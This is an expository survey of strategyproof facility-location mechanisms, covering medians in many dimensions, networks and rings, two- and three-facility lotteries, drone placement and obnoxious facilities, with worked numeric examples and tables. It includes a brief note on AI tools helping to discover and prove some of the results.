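Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, showed that the coordinate-wise median's total distance is at most √(6√3 − 8) ≈ 1.547 times the lowest possible in any number of dimensions. For the ratio to reach √d, each user would have to differ from the chosen point in only one coordinate and from the best point by the same amount in every coordinate, which is possible only in two dimensions. To find the worst case, Gravin and Jia fixed the chosen point and the best point, then looked for the user locations that maximize the ratio when half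 the users must lie on each side of the chosen point on every axis. Their examples come closer to 1.547 as the number of dimensions grows, so the bound is nearly exact in high dimensions.

Random axes help less in many dimensions than in the plane. Barak shows that their ratio in many dimensions is at most 1.547 and at least about √2, and conjectures that √2 is the true limit. The lower bound again comes from two clusters and a distant user. On almost every axis, the facility takes its coordinate from one cluster or the other, and with many axes each cluster supplies about half of the coordinates. The facility is then nearly equally far from both clusters, at about 0.71 times the distance between them, so a pair of users, one from each cluster, travels a total of about √2 times the distance between the clusters.

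Rules that always place the facility at a reported location have about the same limit. If users are spread at random over a sphere in many dimensions, almost any two of them are about √2 times the radius apart, while the centre is one radius from every user.

### Other ways of adding up distances

Chan and colleagues (2026) compared three strategyproof rules in the plane. They measured cost as (Σ dᵢᵖ)^(1/p), where dᵢ is user *i*'s distance from the facility and a larger *p* gives more weight to long trips. For the rule that tosses a coin to choose between the mean and a randomly drawn user's report, the table shows the ratio they could guarantee for large towns.

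| *p* | Median on fixed axes | Median on random axes | Coin toss between mean and random user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (total distance) | 1.414 | 1.273 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.414 | 1.353 | 1.424 |
| 2 (root of the sum of squares) | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.207 |
| 3 | 1.587 | 1.587 | 1.424 |
| ∞ (maximum distance) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Choosing the axes at random improves the guarantee only if *p* is below 2. At *p* = 2, the relevant quantity is the sum of the squared coordinate differences. By Pythagoras's theorem, this sum is the same for every choice of axes, so averaging over them does not help.

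From about *p* = 1.6, the coin toss has the best guarantee of the three, though it is strategyproof only in expectation.

For values of *p* between 1 and 2, Chan and colleagues had only upper and lower bounds for random axes. Song proved that the lower bound is exact, which lowers the guarantee at *p* = 1.5 only from 1.3530 to 1.3525. Song stresses that the result concerns only random axes and does not show that this rule is the best truthful lottery.

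### Networks without loops

On a road network, users travel along the roads and the facility must stand on one of them. A network with no loops is a tree, and it has only one route between any two points. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* describes how to find a median of a tree. The planner starts at any junction, moves along a road as long as more than half of the users live in that direction, and stops when no direction has more than half.

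For example, suppose three villages lie at the ends of three roads that meet at a junction. If two users live in the first village, two in the second and one in the third, the facility goes to the junction. If three live in the first and one in each of the others, it goes to the first village. A user can move the facility only by lying about which direction from it she lives in, and this moves it away from her. The rule also minimises total distance, because moving the facility away from this point lengthens the trip for at least half of the users. Requiring truthfulness therefore adds no total distance on a tree, just as it adds none on a single road.

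Schummer and Vohra (2001), in *Strategy-proof Location on a Network*, described all deterministic strategyproof rules that can place the facility at any point on a tree. When all users live along one path through the tree, the rule must be one of Moulin's medians with fixed points, which may give some users more influence than others. Where two paths overlap, the fixed points for one must agree with those for the other.

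### Why a loop changes the result

Suppose three users live on a ring road 12 kilometres long, at kilometres 0, 1.5 and 7. The planner wants the lowest total distance and builds at 0, where the total is 1.5 + 5 = 6.5. If the user at 1.5 reports 2.5, the total distance to the reported locations is lowest at 2.5, so the planner builds there, 1 kilometre from her instead of 1.5.

On a straight road, she could not have gained by reporting a location further from the facility, because the user at 7 would have stayed on the same side of her. On the ring, the shortest way to the user at 7 is anticlockwise from 0 but clockwise from 2.5. Moving her report clockwise took it further from the user at 0 but closer to the user at 7.

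Another kind of median does not solve the problem. Suppose a strategyproof rule builds at the middle user whenever all three users fit on half of the ring, as the median on a road would. Users at 0, 1 and 7 fit on half of the ring, along the arc from 7 through 0 to 1, so the rule builds at 0.

Now suppose the third user is at 2.5 and the others are still at 0 and 7. If the first were at 1 instead of 0, or the last at 6 instead of 7, all three would fit on half of the ring and the facility would go to 2.5. A user at 1 must not gain by reporting 0, so the facility has to be at least 1.5 from the point 1. Likewise, it has to be at least 3.5 from the point 6. That leaves only 2.5 and the stretch from 9.5 to 11.5. Every point in that stretch is at least 3 from the user at 2.5, who could report 1 and get the facility at 0, a distance of 2.5, so the facility must go to 2.5.

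Finally, put the third user at 1.5. She can get the facility placed at 2.5 by reporting 2.5, so an honest report must bring it within 1 kilometre of her. It must also be at least 4.5 kilometres from 6, again because a user at 6 would otherwise gain by reporting 7. The facility must therefore be between 0.5 and 1.5. But then a user at 1, who gets the facility at 0 if she is honest, can report 1.5 and have it within half a kilometre of her, so no such rule can be strategyproof.

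Schummer and Vohra proved the general result that, on a single ring, every deterministic strategyproof rule that can place the facility anywhere is a dictatorship. The theorem also applies when colleagues choose a time for a daily task, because the "locations" are hours on a 24-hour clock, which forms a ring.

If the network has side roads as well as loops, one user still dictates the facility's location whenever she lives on a loop or on a road between loops. If she lives up a side road, the others can influence the choice, but the facility must be at least as close to her as the nearest point on any loop.

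Most towns have loops in their road networks, but the theorem assumes that users and the facility can be anywhere along the roads. On a regular grid of streets where everyone lives at a crossing and the facility must stand at one, the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for walking distances and minimises their total. Each walking distance is the sum of an east–west part and a north–south part, and a user minimises both by reporting honestly.

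### How much is lost on a network

*Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* gives the ratios that strategyproof rules can guarantee for *n* users. For lotteries judged by total distance on networks with loops, the table shows only the ratio that random dictatorship guarantees.

| Network | Total distance, no lottery | Total distance, lottery | Maximum distance, no lottery | Maximum distance, lottery |
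|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Tree | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 2/(n + 2) |
| Ring | n − 1 | 2 − 2/n | 2 | 1.5 |
| Any network | n − 1 | 2 − 2/n | 2 | 2 |

The ratio of n − 1 occurs when the dictator lives in one place and everybody else lives in another. With 100 users, building at the dictator's location makes the total distance 99 times what it would be if the planner built where the other 99 live.

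Random dictatorship avoids this. For any site *y*, the distance between two users is at most the length of a detour through *y*. If the planner builds at a random user's location, the expected total distance is therefore at most

(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (d(xᵢ, y) + d(y, xⱼ)) = (2 − 2/n) Σᵢ d(xᵢ, y).

The proof doesn't depend on any property of roads, so the bound holds wherever a detour is never shorter than the direct route. But whether a group can lie together so that all of its members gain depends on the network. On a ring, no group can. At a junction of three roads, with one user 1 kilometre along each, honest reports leave every user 4/3 kilometres from the facility on average. If all three report the junction instead, each is 1 kilometre away, so they all gain.

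For three users on a ring, some truthful lotteries do better than random dictatorship. *Strategyproof Facility Location for Three Agents on a Circle* (Meir, 2019) gives a rule that picks each user's location with probability proportional to the distance between the other two, which favours users who are close to another user. For users at 0, 1.5 and 7, the probabilities are 5.5/12, 5/12 and 1.5/12. The expected total distance is 7.2 kilometres, compared with 8 for random dictatorship and a minimum of 6.5. Another rule in the same paper has a ratio of 7/6, compared with 4/3 for random dictatorship.

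The known lower bounds are far below these ratios. *Strategyproof Facility Location for Five Agents on a Circle using PCD* (2025) lists 1.0456 as the best lower bound for three users and none for five, and reports that the best rule on a circle is unknown. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* conjectured in 2009 that no truthful lottery on a circle can keep its ratio below 2 by a fixed margin as the number of users grows.

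On some trees with many branches, no truthful lottery can guarantee an expected maximum distance much below 2 times the optimum when there are many users. On a ring, a truthful lottery achieves 1.5 times the optimum, as on a line. If all users fit on half of the ring, the planner treats that half as a line and uses Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery over the locations of the two outermost users and the point halfway between them. Otherwise, the planner marks the point opposite each user. These points divide the ring into arcs, and the planner picks one with probability proportional to its length and builds at its midpoint.

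The users at 0, 1.5 and 7 do not all fit on one half of the ring. The points opposite them are 6, 7.5 and 1, so the facility goes to one of the midpoints between neighbouring opposite points, which are 3.5, 6.75 and 10.25, with probabilities 5/12, 1.5/12 and 5.5/12. The farthest user is then 3.6 kilometres from the facility on average, while the best location would reduce this distance to 3.25 kilometres.

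## What happens when there are two or more facilities?

When a town opens several identical facilities, each user goes to the nearest one. With a single facility on a line, placing it at the median reported location gives users no reason to lie and minimizes the total distance. With two facilities, the planner can't guarantee both, and some natural extensions of the median fail badly.

### Why users can manipulate the best pair

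Suppose four users live at 0, 10, 10 and 21, and the planner opens two facilities where they minimize the total distance from the reported locations to their nearest facilities. If everyone is honest, the facilities go to 10 and 21, and the user at 0 travels 10. If she reports −2 instead, she appears to be 12 away from the two users at 10, while the user at 21 is 11 away from them. The planner then opens the facilities at −2 and 10, and she travels 2.

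The two outlying users compete for a facility, and the planner gives it to whoever seems more remote. If the user on the right lived at 20.01, the user at 0 could report −0.02 and cut her distance to the nearest facility from 10 to 0.02. *Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Fullerton, Hu and Plaxton, 2025) uses towns like this one to prove that no fixed factor limits how much a user can gain by lying.

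A planner could use only the order of the reports, as the median does, and place two facilities at the 25th and 75th percentiles. This is strategyproof because a user who lies can only move a facility away from herself. But if 90 users live at 0 and 10 live at 10, both facilities go to 0 and the ten users at 10 travel 10 each. Placing one facility at each location would reduce the total distance to zero, so the approximation ratio is infinite.

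### Opening at the two ends

Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed placing the two facilities at the leftmost and rightmost reported locations. The two end users then have a facility exactly where they are, and any other user who lies can only move a facility outwards, away from herself. For users at 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10, the total distance is 8, compared with 7 for the best pair of locations, 1 and 7.

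The rule's ratio is n − 2. To prove that it is no higher, let *C* be the total distance users travel in the best solution. If the left facility serves a user in that solution, her distance from the leftmost user is at most the sum of their two trips, which is at most *C*. Likewise, a user served by the right facility is at most *C* from the rightmost user. Under the rule, the two end users travel nothing and each of the other n − 2 travels at most *C*, so the total is at most (n − 2)*C*.

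The ratio can be that high. Suppose one user lives at 0, 98 live at 1 and one lives at 1,000. Facilities at 1 and 1,000 give a total distance of 1, but facilities at the two ends, 0 and 1,000, give 98.

*On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games* (Fotakis and Tzamos, 2012) proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule does better than opening at the two ends when there are five or more users. Any such rule with a finite ratio either always opens at the two ends or has a dictator, a fixed user who always gets a facility where she says she is. In the town of 100 users, suppose the dictator is the user at 0, so one facility opens there. If the other facility is to the left of 2, the user at 1,000 travels more than 998. If it is at 2 or further right, it is no closer to the 98 users at 1 than the facility at 0 is, so they travel 1 each.

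A dictator rule with a finite ratio, n − 1, does exist. The planner opens one facility at the dictator's report and finds the distance from there to the farthest report on each side. The other facility goes on the side with the larger distance. Its distance from the dictator is the larger distance or twice the smaller one, whichever is greater. With the user at 4 as dictator and the others at 0, 1, 7 and 10, the two distances are 4 and 6, so the second facility goes to 4 + 8 = 12. This is past the last user, but the doubling stops the user at 0 from attracting the facility by reporting −2.1. The left side would then have the larger distance, but the facility would go to 4 − 12 = −8, which is 8 away from her, while the facility at the dictator's report is only 4 away.

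Fullerton and colleagues note that when the facilities must be on the line, growth with the number of users is unavoidable even if the planner tolerates lies that cut a user's distance by up to some constant factor.

With three or more facilities, Fotakis and Tzamos proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats users alike has a finite ratio, even when there is only one more user than facilities. They left open whether a rule with a dictator can have a finite ratio. The result also holds for the maximum distance, because the total is at most *n* times the maximum.

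A simple rule for placing three facilities can reward lying. Suppose the planner opens facilities at the two outermost reports and places the third at the report furthest from the nearer of those two. With users at 0, 3, 6 and 10, the third facility goes to 6, and the user at 3 travels 3. If she reports 5, the third facility goes there instead, because 5 is further from its nearer end than 6 is, and she travels only 2.

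When roads branch to form a tree, placing one facility at a median still minimises the total distance and gives users no reason to lie. But Fotakis and Tzamos proved that for two facilities on three roads that meet at a junction, no deterministic strategyproof rule has a finite ratio, with or without a dictator.

### Drawing users who live far apart

A lottery can keep the ratio from growing with the number of users. In 2010, Lu, Sun, Wang and Zhu proposed the Proportional mechanism, which picks one user uniformly at random and then a second with probability proportional to her distance from the first. It places the two facilities at the locations these users reported.

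Suppose three users are at 0, 1 and 10, so the lowest possible total distance to two facilities is 1. If the planner chose every pair of users' locations with equal probability, the user at 10 would have no facility at her location a third of the time, and the average total would be 3.67. With the Proportional mechanism, this happens only about 6 per cent of the time, and the average total is 1.51.

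The mechanism seems to invite exaggeration, because a remote report has a better chance in the second draw. To see why lying still doesn't pay, note first that a user's report has no effect on the first draw. If the planner draws her first, honesty puts a facility at her home. Otherwise, let *t* be her distance from the user drawn first, and let *W* be the sum of the other users' distances from that user. For each of these others, multiply her distance from the first user by the distance our user would travel if the planner drew her second, and call the sum of these products *A*. An honest report then gives our user an average distance of A/(W + t). If she moves her report by *r*, to a distance t′ from the first user, her average becomes

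(A + t′ · min(t, r)) / (W + t′).

The added term covers the draws in which the planner opens a facility at her false report. She then travels *r* to that facility or *t* to the other one, whichever is shorter. A lie can help only if t′ is larger than *t* and A(t′ − t) is greater than t′ · min(t, r) · (W + t). But *A* is at most tW, because she can always go to the first user's facility. Because t′ − t is at most *r* and smaller than t′, A(t′ − t) is at most t′ · min(t, r) · W, which is too small for the lie to help. The proof uses only the fact that detours are never shorter than direct routes, so it also works in the plane and on any road network.

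The mechanism's total distance is on average at most four times the lowest possible. The average comes close to this limit when 100 users live at 0, one lives a metre away and one lives 10 kilometres away. The lowest possible total is 1 metre, and the mechanism's average is 3.92 metres. About half of that average comes from the 1-in-102 chance that the planner opens the first facility at the home of the user a metre away. The planner then usually opens the second facility at the remote user's home, and the 100 users at 0 walk a metre each. About one time in a hundred, the second facility opens at 0 instead, and the remote user travels about 10 kilometres.

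### Mixing two lotteries

For sixteen years, nobody found a truthful lottery with a ratio below 4. *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Ma and Peng, August 2026) gave the first, which combines the Proportional mechanism with a new one called Global Pair. Global Pair places the facilities at the locations of two users, choosing each pair with probability proportional to the distance between them. For users at 0, 1 and 10, the three pairs have weights 1, 9 and 10, so Global Pair leaves out the user at 10 with probability 1/20. The users' total distance to their nearest facility is 1.40 on average.

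Global Pair also has a ratio of 4, but it does worst in different towns. The lowest possible total is 1 in every town in the table except the last, so the averages for those towns are also ratios.

| Users | Lowest total | Proportional | Global Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | 1.51 | 1.40 |
| 100 at 0, one at 1, one at 10,000 | 1 | 3.92 | 2.97 |
| 100 at 0, 100 at 1, one at 2 | 1 | 2.95 | 3.88 |
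| 0, 1, 4, 7, 10 | 7 | 8.88 | 8.85 |

Global Pair, which draws a pair of users by distance, is equivalent to drawing the first user with probability proportional to her total distance from everyone, and then the second as in the Proportional mechanism. It therefore favours remote users in both draws. This helps in the town with a user at 10,000, whom the planner must not leave out. It hurts when 100 users live at 0, 100 at 1 and one at 2, because a facility at 2 leaves 100 users at distance 1 from the nearest facility. Global Pair puts a facility there 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent for the Proportional mechanism.

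Ma and Peng measure this difference with a number they call dispersion. Take the best pair of facilities, let δ be the distance between them, and let cᵢ be user *i*'s distance from the nearer one. The dispersion is

h = Σ cᵢ · min(cᵢ/δ, 1) / Σ cᵢ.

It is close to 0 if all users live near one of the two facilities, compared with the distance between them, and close to 1 if most of the travelling falls on users who are at least δ away. It is 0.0001 for the town with a user at 10,000, and 1 for the town with a user at 2. Ma and Peng proved that the ratio in a town with dispersion *h* is at most 3 + h for Global Pair and 4 − h/2 for the Proportional mechanism. If the planner uses the Proportional mechanism with probability 2/3 and Global Pair with probability 1/3, the bound is

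(2/3)(4 − h/2) + (1/3)(3 + h) = 11/3 ≈ 3.67,

whatever the dispersion. The odds of using each lottery don't depend on the reports, so the mixture is truthful wherever both parts are.

Later the same month, *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location* (Jia, 2026) independently presented the same mixture and proved a stronger bound for the Proportional mechanism on a line, 4 − 0.928h. The best mixture then uses Proportional with probability 0.519, which lowers the ratio to 3.519. No other fixed probability gives a lower ratio, because of towns like the second and third in the table.

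Unlike the Proportional mechanism, Global Pair is not truthful on every road network. The proof that it is truthful relies on Ptolemy's inequality, under which the product of a quadrilateral's diagonals is at most the sum of the products of its opposite sides. Straight-line distances and distances on trees satisfy this inequality, but distances on roads with loops may not. Ma and Peng give an example with two junctions, *x* and *y*, each joined by roads 1 kilometre long to the same three villages. Eleven users live at *x* and one lives in each village. One of the eleven can lower her average distance from 0.1538 to 0.1525 kilometres by reporting *y*, because her false report then forms a pair with each of her ten neighbours, and any such pair places a facility at *x*, where she lives.

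These ratios are for the worst-case towns. If many users are spread evenly along a road, the average total distance is about 1.39 times the lowest possible with the Proportional mechanism, 1.40 times with Global Pair, and twice with facilities at the two ends. With five users or fewer, placing the facilities at the two ends is safer, because its worst-case ratio, n − 2, is at most 3.

### How much better could a lottery be?

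Ma and Peng also proved that no truthful lottery for two facilities can guarantee a ratio below (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.207. The previous limit, from 2009, was 1.045. Choosing the best facilities for the reported locations is not truthful. Suppose 100 users live at 0, 59 at 1 and 100 at 2. The best facilities are at 0 and 2, with a total distance of 59. If one of the users at 1 reports −200, the best facilities for the reported locations are at −200 and 1, with a total distance of 200, so the user who lied gets a facility at their real location.

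Let *a* be the average distance from point 1 to the nearer facility when everyone is honest. The false report must not reduce this distance, or the user would gain by lying. The other 58 users at 1 share her true location, so each is also at least *a* away after her report. In a town where someone really lived at −200, these 58 users would add at least 58*a* to a total that is at least 200 without them. The planner could keep *a* small by often opening a facility near 1, but the total in the original town is at least 100 − 41*a*, which exceeds 59 whenever *a* is below 1. Even the best compromise, *a* ≈ 0.71, leaves one of the two towns with at least 1.205 times its lowest possible total. With more users in the right proportions, this figure rises to 1.207.

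The best possible ratio on a line is therefore between 1.207 and 3.519. No fixed mixture of these two lotteries achieves a ratio below 3.519, so improving on it will require a different kind of rule.

### Three facilities

Lu and colleagues found that users can manipulate the obvious extension of the Proportional mechanism, which draws a third user with probability proportional to her distance from the nearer of the first two. In 2010 they asked whether any truthful lottery for three or more facilities has a ratio that doesn't grow with the number of users. In August 2026, two papers answered the question for three facilities on a line.

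Aziz and colleagues proposed the Random-Anchor Volume mechanism. The planner picks one user uniformly at random as the anchor. For each pair of other users, it considers the pair's reported locations together with the anchor's, and multiplies the two distances between neighbouring locations along the road. It then picks a pair with probability proportional to this product and opens three facilities, one at the anchor's reported location and one at each of the pair's.

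Suppose four users are at 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the anchor is at 0. The pair at 1 and 4 has weight 1 × 3 = 3, the pair at 1 and 7 has 1 × 6 = 6, and the pair at 4 and 7 has 4 × 3 = 12. The planner therefore draws these pairs with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Jia's Product-Gap mechanism has no anchor. It gives every set of three users a weight equal to the product of its two gaps and draws a set in one step. The table gives the results of both lotteries.

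| Facilities | User without one, and her distance | Random-Anchor Volume | Product-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4 | 7 (3 away) | 10.9% | 10% |
| 0, 1, 7 | 4 (3 away) | 21.0% | 20% |
| 0, 4, 7 | 1 (1 away) | 37.9% | 40% |
| 1, 4, 7 | 0 (1 away) | 30.2% | 30% |
| Average total distance | | 1.64 | 1.60 |

The lowest possible total is 1. A set of users has a high weight only if both gaps are large, and its weight is zero if two of its members share a location. With two facilities, there is only one gap, so Random-Anchor Volume is the same as the Proportional mechanism, and Product-Gap is the same as Global Pair.

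Jia shows that the planner can also run Product-Gap by cutting the sorted row of users into three blocks and drawing one user from each block with equal odds. The probability of each pair of cuts is proportional to the product of the lengths of the two gaps cut and the numbers of users in the three blocks. For the four users, the planner separates {0, 1}, {4} and {7} with probability 0.6. The rule is thus a random dictatorship within each block, and it tends to cut at longer gaps.

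Both mechanisms are strategyproof in expectation for three facilities. For Random-Anchor Volume, Aziz and colleagues fix the anchor and compare a user's average distance under an honest and a false report. They split the difference into parts that each involve three of the other users. Within each part, a lie may help the user in one of three terms, but the other two offset that gain. For Product-Gap, Jia removes the other users one at a time, starting with the one nearest to the potential liar, and shows that putting each of them back never makes lying more attractive.

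The ratio for three facilities is at most 8 for Random-Anchor Volume and exactly 6 for Product-Gap. Product-Gap gets close to 6 if one user lives at 0 and 100 users live at each of 1, 2 and 3. The lowest possible total distance is 1, with facilities at 1, 2 and 3, but Product-Gap's average is 5.71 because it puts a facility at 0 nearly 5 per cent of the time, and 100 users then have to travel. For a large number of users spread evenly along a road, Product-Gap's average total is 1.43 times the lowest possible.

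The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol discovered Random-Anchor Volume and proved the results in Aziz and colleagues' paper. They checked the proofs and describe their own part as mainly asking the questions and turning the material into a paper. They had also thought of the rule that Jia calls Product-Gap, and ChatGPT gave them what appeared to be a proof that it is truthful for three facilities. They left that question for later work, and Jia's paper settled it. Jia used AI tools for writing and for filling in parts of proofs, but credits the mechanisms and main ideas to human work. Ma and Peng used ChatGPT in a similar way, particularly to work out the best guarantee that a mixture of their two lotteries could achieve.

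### Why both lotteries fail at four facilities

Both mechanisms extend to any number *k* of facilities, using the product of all *k* − 1 gaps as the weight. If users report honestly, the ratio is at most 4(*k* − 1) for Random-Anchor Volume and 2*k* for Product-Gap. But with four or more facilities, some users can gain by lying.

In Jia's example, the liar and 100 neighbours live at 0. One user lives at 1, one at −1, and a huge crowd just to the left of −1. If the liar reports her true location, any set that includes both her and a neighbour has weight zero, because the gap between them is zero. If she reports 0.001, all these sets get a small positive weight. Each of them puts a facility at 0, so she has no distance to travel if one is drawn. They also make the planner less likely to draw a set with no facility at 0. The planner may now open a facility at 0.001 and not at 0, but that adds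 very little to her distance. With three facilities, the proofs show that a liar's gain from this dilution never outweighs her loss from lying. Aziz and colleagues use nearly the same arrangement of users against Random-Anchor Volume.

This example wouldn't worry a planner, since it needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰ users and the lie lowers the liar's average distance by only three parts in a million. But nobody has shown that the gains are this small in every town.

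Jia also shows how to extend such results to other numbers of facilities by adding a user far from all the others. She is so far away that the planner almost always opens a facility at her reported location, and the rest of the lottery works as if there were one facility fewer. A successful lie with four facilities therefore also works with five or more. For the same reason, truthfulness with three facilities implies truthfulness with two.

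As of December 2026, it still seems to be an open question whether any truthful lottery for four or more facilities has a ratio that doesn't depend on the number of users. Aziz and colleagues suggest replacing the product of gaps with another function of the chosen locations.

### Giving everyone the same average distance

*Strategy-Proof Facility Location for Concave Cost Functions* (2013), also by Fotakis and Tzamos, presents an older lottery called Equal Cost, which is truthful and has a finite ratio for any number of facilities on a line. The planner covers all reports with *k* separate intervals of the same length ℓ, where ℓ is as small as possible. The planner then tosses one coin. On heads, it opens facilities at the left end of the first interval, the right end of the second, the left end of the third and so on. On tails, it uses the opposite ends.

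With two facilities and users at 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10, the intervals could run from 0 to 4 and from 7 to 11. The facilities go either to 0 and 11 or to 4 and 7. The user at 10 is 1 or 3 away from the nearest facility, and the user at 4 is 4 or 0 away. Each user's distance averages 2, half the length of an interval.

A lie that lengthens the intervals only raises the liar's average distance. Suppose a lie shortens them to ℓ′. The shorter intervals can't also cover her true location, or the planner would have used length ℓ′ when she was honest. If she is *s* outside the nearest interval, her average distance is s + ℓ′/2. Intervals of length ℓ′ + s would have covered everybody, so ℓ is at most ℓ′ + s. Her average is therefore at least ℓ − ℓ′/2, which is more than the ℓ/2 she gets by being honest. The same argument applies to the member of a group of liars who is furthest outside the intervals,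 so the rule is also group-strategyproof.

Even the best solution leaves somebody at least ℓ/2 away. Equal Cost never leaves anybody more than ℓ away, so its ratio for the maximum distance is at most 2. Chan and colleagues report that with two facilities, 2 is also the best ratio a deterministic strategyproof rule can achieve for this objective, and that opening the facilities at the two ends achieves it. With three or more facilities, no such rule that treats users alike has a finite ratio, while Equal Cost still guarantees 2.

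Equal Cost guarantees only that the total distance is at most *n* times the lowest possible, because everyone travels ℓ/2 on average even if the best solution leaves just one person with a trip. This guarantee is weak for a large town, but the rule does much better where people are spread out. On an evenly settled road, its total is twice the lowest possible, whatever the number of facilities.

### Changing the rules of the game

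A planner can get better guarantees by controlling which facility people use. In the winner-imposing version of the Proportional mechanism, the planner draws *k* users one after another, each with probability proportional to her distance from the nearest facility so far. Each user drawn must use the facility at her own reported location, and everyone else may go to the nearest one. Cheng and Zhou explain that this penalises a liar only if her lie gets her a facility. If that facility is 5 kilometres from her home, she has to travel there even if another is next door. The rule is strategyproof for any number of facilities, and its ratio is at most 4*k*.

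For three facilities, that guarantee is 12, and Product-Gap now achieves 6 on a line without forcing anyone to use a particular facility. Forcing users is still useful for four or more facilities, where the guarantee of 16 or more doesn't depend on the number of users, and for three or more in the plane. It suits a school district that assigns pupils to schools, but hardly a town that installs charging stations.

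Cheng and Zhou also describe a case in which the planner may open any number of facilities but pays a fixed price for each. A winner-imposing lottery then keeps the sum of building and travel costs to at most 8 times the lowest possible.

If the facilities can stand away from the road, as antennas can, a planner can also limit lying without a lottery. Fullerton and colleagues start from the pair of locations on the road with the lowest total distance, then move each facility away from the road by that total divided by the number of users it serves. They count a user's distance as the distance along the road plus the distance away from it. In the town with users at 0, 10, 10 and 21, the lowest total is 10. The facility at 10 serves three users and moves 3.33 from the road, and the one at 21 serves one user and moves 10.

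The user at 0 is then 13.33 from the nearer facility. If she reports −2, the planner builds a facility level with −2 but 11 from the road, so she is 13 away. She gains only 0.33 by lying, whereas the same lie cut her distance from 10 to 2 when the facilities were on the road. Fullerton and colleagues prove that no lie improves a user's distance by more than a constant factor. Moving the facilities off the road adds at most twice the lowest total distance, so the total is at most 3 times the lowest. A small change in the reports can still move the facilities a long way, as it does here. The paper gives a second rule that avoids this and still keeps both the gain from lying and the total distance within constant factors.

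Finally, when there is one facility fewer than there are users, the planner only has to decide who goes without one. The Inversely Proportional mechanism leaves a user out with probability inversely proportional to her distance from her nearest neighbour. For users at 0, 1, 4 and 7, these distances are 1, 1, 3 and 3, so the users at 0 and 1 are each left out with probability 3/8 and the other two with probability 1/8 each. Each user's average distance to the nearest facility is 3/8, and the total is 1.5, slightly less than the 1.60 of Product-Gap and the 1.64 of Random-Anchor Volume.

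According to *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Euclidean and Manhattan Space* (2020), this rule is strategyproof for any kind of distance, with a ratio of *n*/2 for the total and *n* for the maximum. Another lottery by Fotakis and Tzamos, Pick the Loser, lowers the ratio for the total to 2. But in these same towns, deterministic rules that treat users alike have no finite ratio once there are three or more facilities. If two of the users are close neighbours, the best total is tiny, and a deterministic rule must choose which of them goes without a facility without letting either influence the choice by lying.

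## What if some users want the facility near and others want it far away?

A drone that relays phone signals helps the people it serves but interferes with the connections of others, who want it far away. Xu and colleagues designed truthful rules for each group separately, then for both together.

### A drone that everyone wants nearby

The users are on the ground in a rectangular field, and the drone hovers above the point (x, y) at a fixed height z₀. A user's signal weakens in proportion to her distance from the drone raised to a power α, which is between 2 and 6 depending on the surroundings. To keep her connection at the quality she needs, user *i* must therefore transmit with power

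cᵢ = wᵢ · ((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + z₀²)^(α/2).

Doubling the distance multiplies her power by 4 if α = 2 and by 16 if α = 4. Her weight wᵢ is larger if she uses a more demanding application. The planner can tell the weights from the type of traffic but has to ask users for their locations. It aims to minimize the total power.

At α = 2 the best point is the weighted mean, but users can shift it by exaggerating. Xu and colleagues instead use the weighted median on each axis, counting each report in proportion to the user's weight. This is strategyproof for any α, because a user always needs more power at a greater distance, and the planner doesn't need to know α. If users can lie about their type of traffic, the planner can ignore the weights and take the plain median, but the guarantee worsens by a factor of the largest weight divided by the smallest.

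The weighted median's total power is at most 2^((3α−4)/2) times the lowest possible. On a single axis, the median's sum of α-th powers can be as high as 2^(α−1) times the lowest. Combining the axes multiplies this ratio by at most 2^(α/2−1), because (a² + b²)^(α/2) is at least a^α + b^α and at most 2^(α/2−1) times that sum.

The table compares the formula with a simple bad case. All users have equal weights, and slightly more than half stand at one point while the rest stand at another point due east. The median puts the drone above the larger group, but the best place is about halfway between the two points.

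| α | Formula | Two crowds, drone near the ground | Two crowds, drone at a height of half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 128 | 32 | 7.9 |

A guarantee of 2 is useful, but a planner learns very little from one of 16. The formula also overstates the worst case for some values of α. At α = 3 the two crowds are already the worst case, because the median on fixed axes has a guarantee of 1.587 for p = 3, and 1.587 cubed is 4. Flying higher helps because it adds the same amount to everyone's squared distance.

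Most sets of users give a lower ratio than the worst case. For α = 2, Xu and colleagues proved that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of users grows, provided the locations are independent draws from one symmetric distribution and the weights are independent of the locations. The total power exceeds the minimum by the total weight times the squared distance between the drone and the weighted mean. This distance shrinks as users are added because the mean and the median both approach the centre of the distribution.

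The theorem works for symmetric crowds that also have users around the centre. Two small, equally popular stands on opposite sides of a stadium are symmetric, but the median falls in whichever stand happens to hold more users, and for a low drone the ratio stays near 2. The normal and uniform distributions that Xu and colleagues mention do have users around the centre. In their simulations with uniformly spread users, the average ratio was close to 1, and using the weights made little difference beyond about ten users.

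### A facility that nobody wants nearby

Researchers call facilities such as landfill sites and power plants "obnoxious". For these, the planner wants to maximize the users' total distance from the facility.

Suppose two users live at 2 and 6 on a road from 0 to 10, both want the facility far away, and the planner maximizes their total distance from it. The total is 8 if the planner builds at 0 and 12 if it builds at 10, so it builds at 10. The user at 6 would prefer 0. If she reports 10, the totals appear to be 12 and 8, and the planner builds at 0. She lies by claiming to live where the planner would otherwise build, whereas a user who wants the facility near her would exaggerate her distance from it.

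The highest total is always at one end of the road, so the planner can count the users on each side of the midpoint and build at the end farther from the majority. Cheng and Zhou credit this rule to Cheng, Yu and Zhang. A user's reported side counts as a vote for the opposite end, so lying about it only adds a vote for the end she likes less. A group cannot gain by lying either.

The vote can choose a much worse location. If 51 users live just left of 5 and 49 live at 10, the planner builds at 10 and the total distance is about 255. At 0 it would be about 745. The ratio between these totals approaches 3 as the two groups become closer in size.

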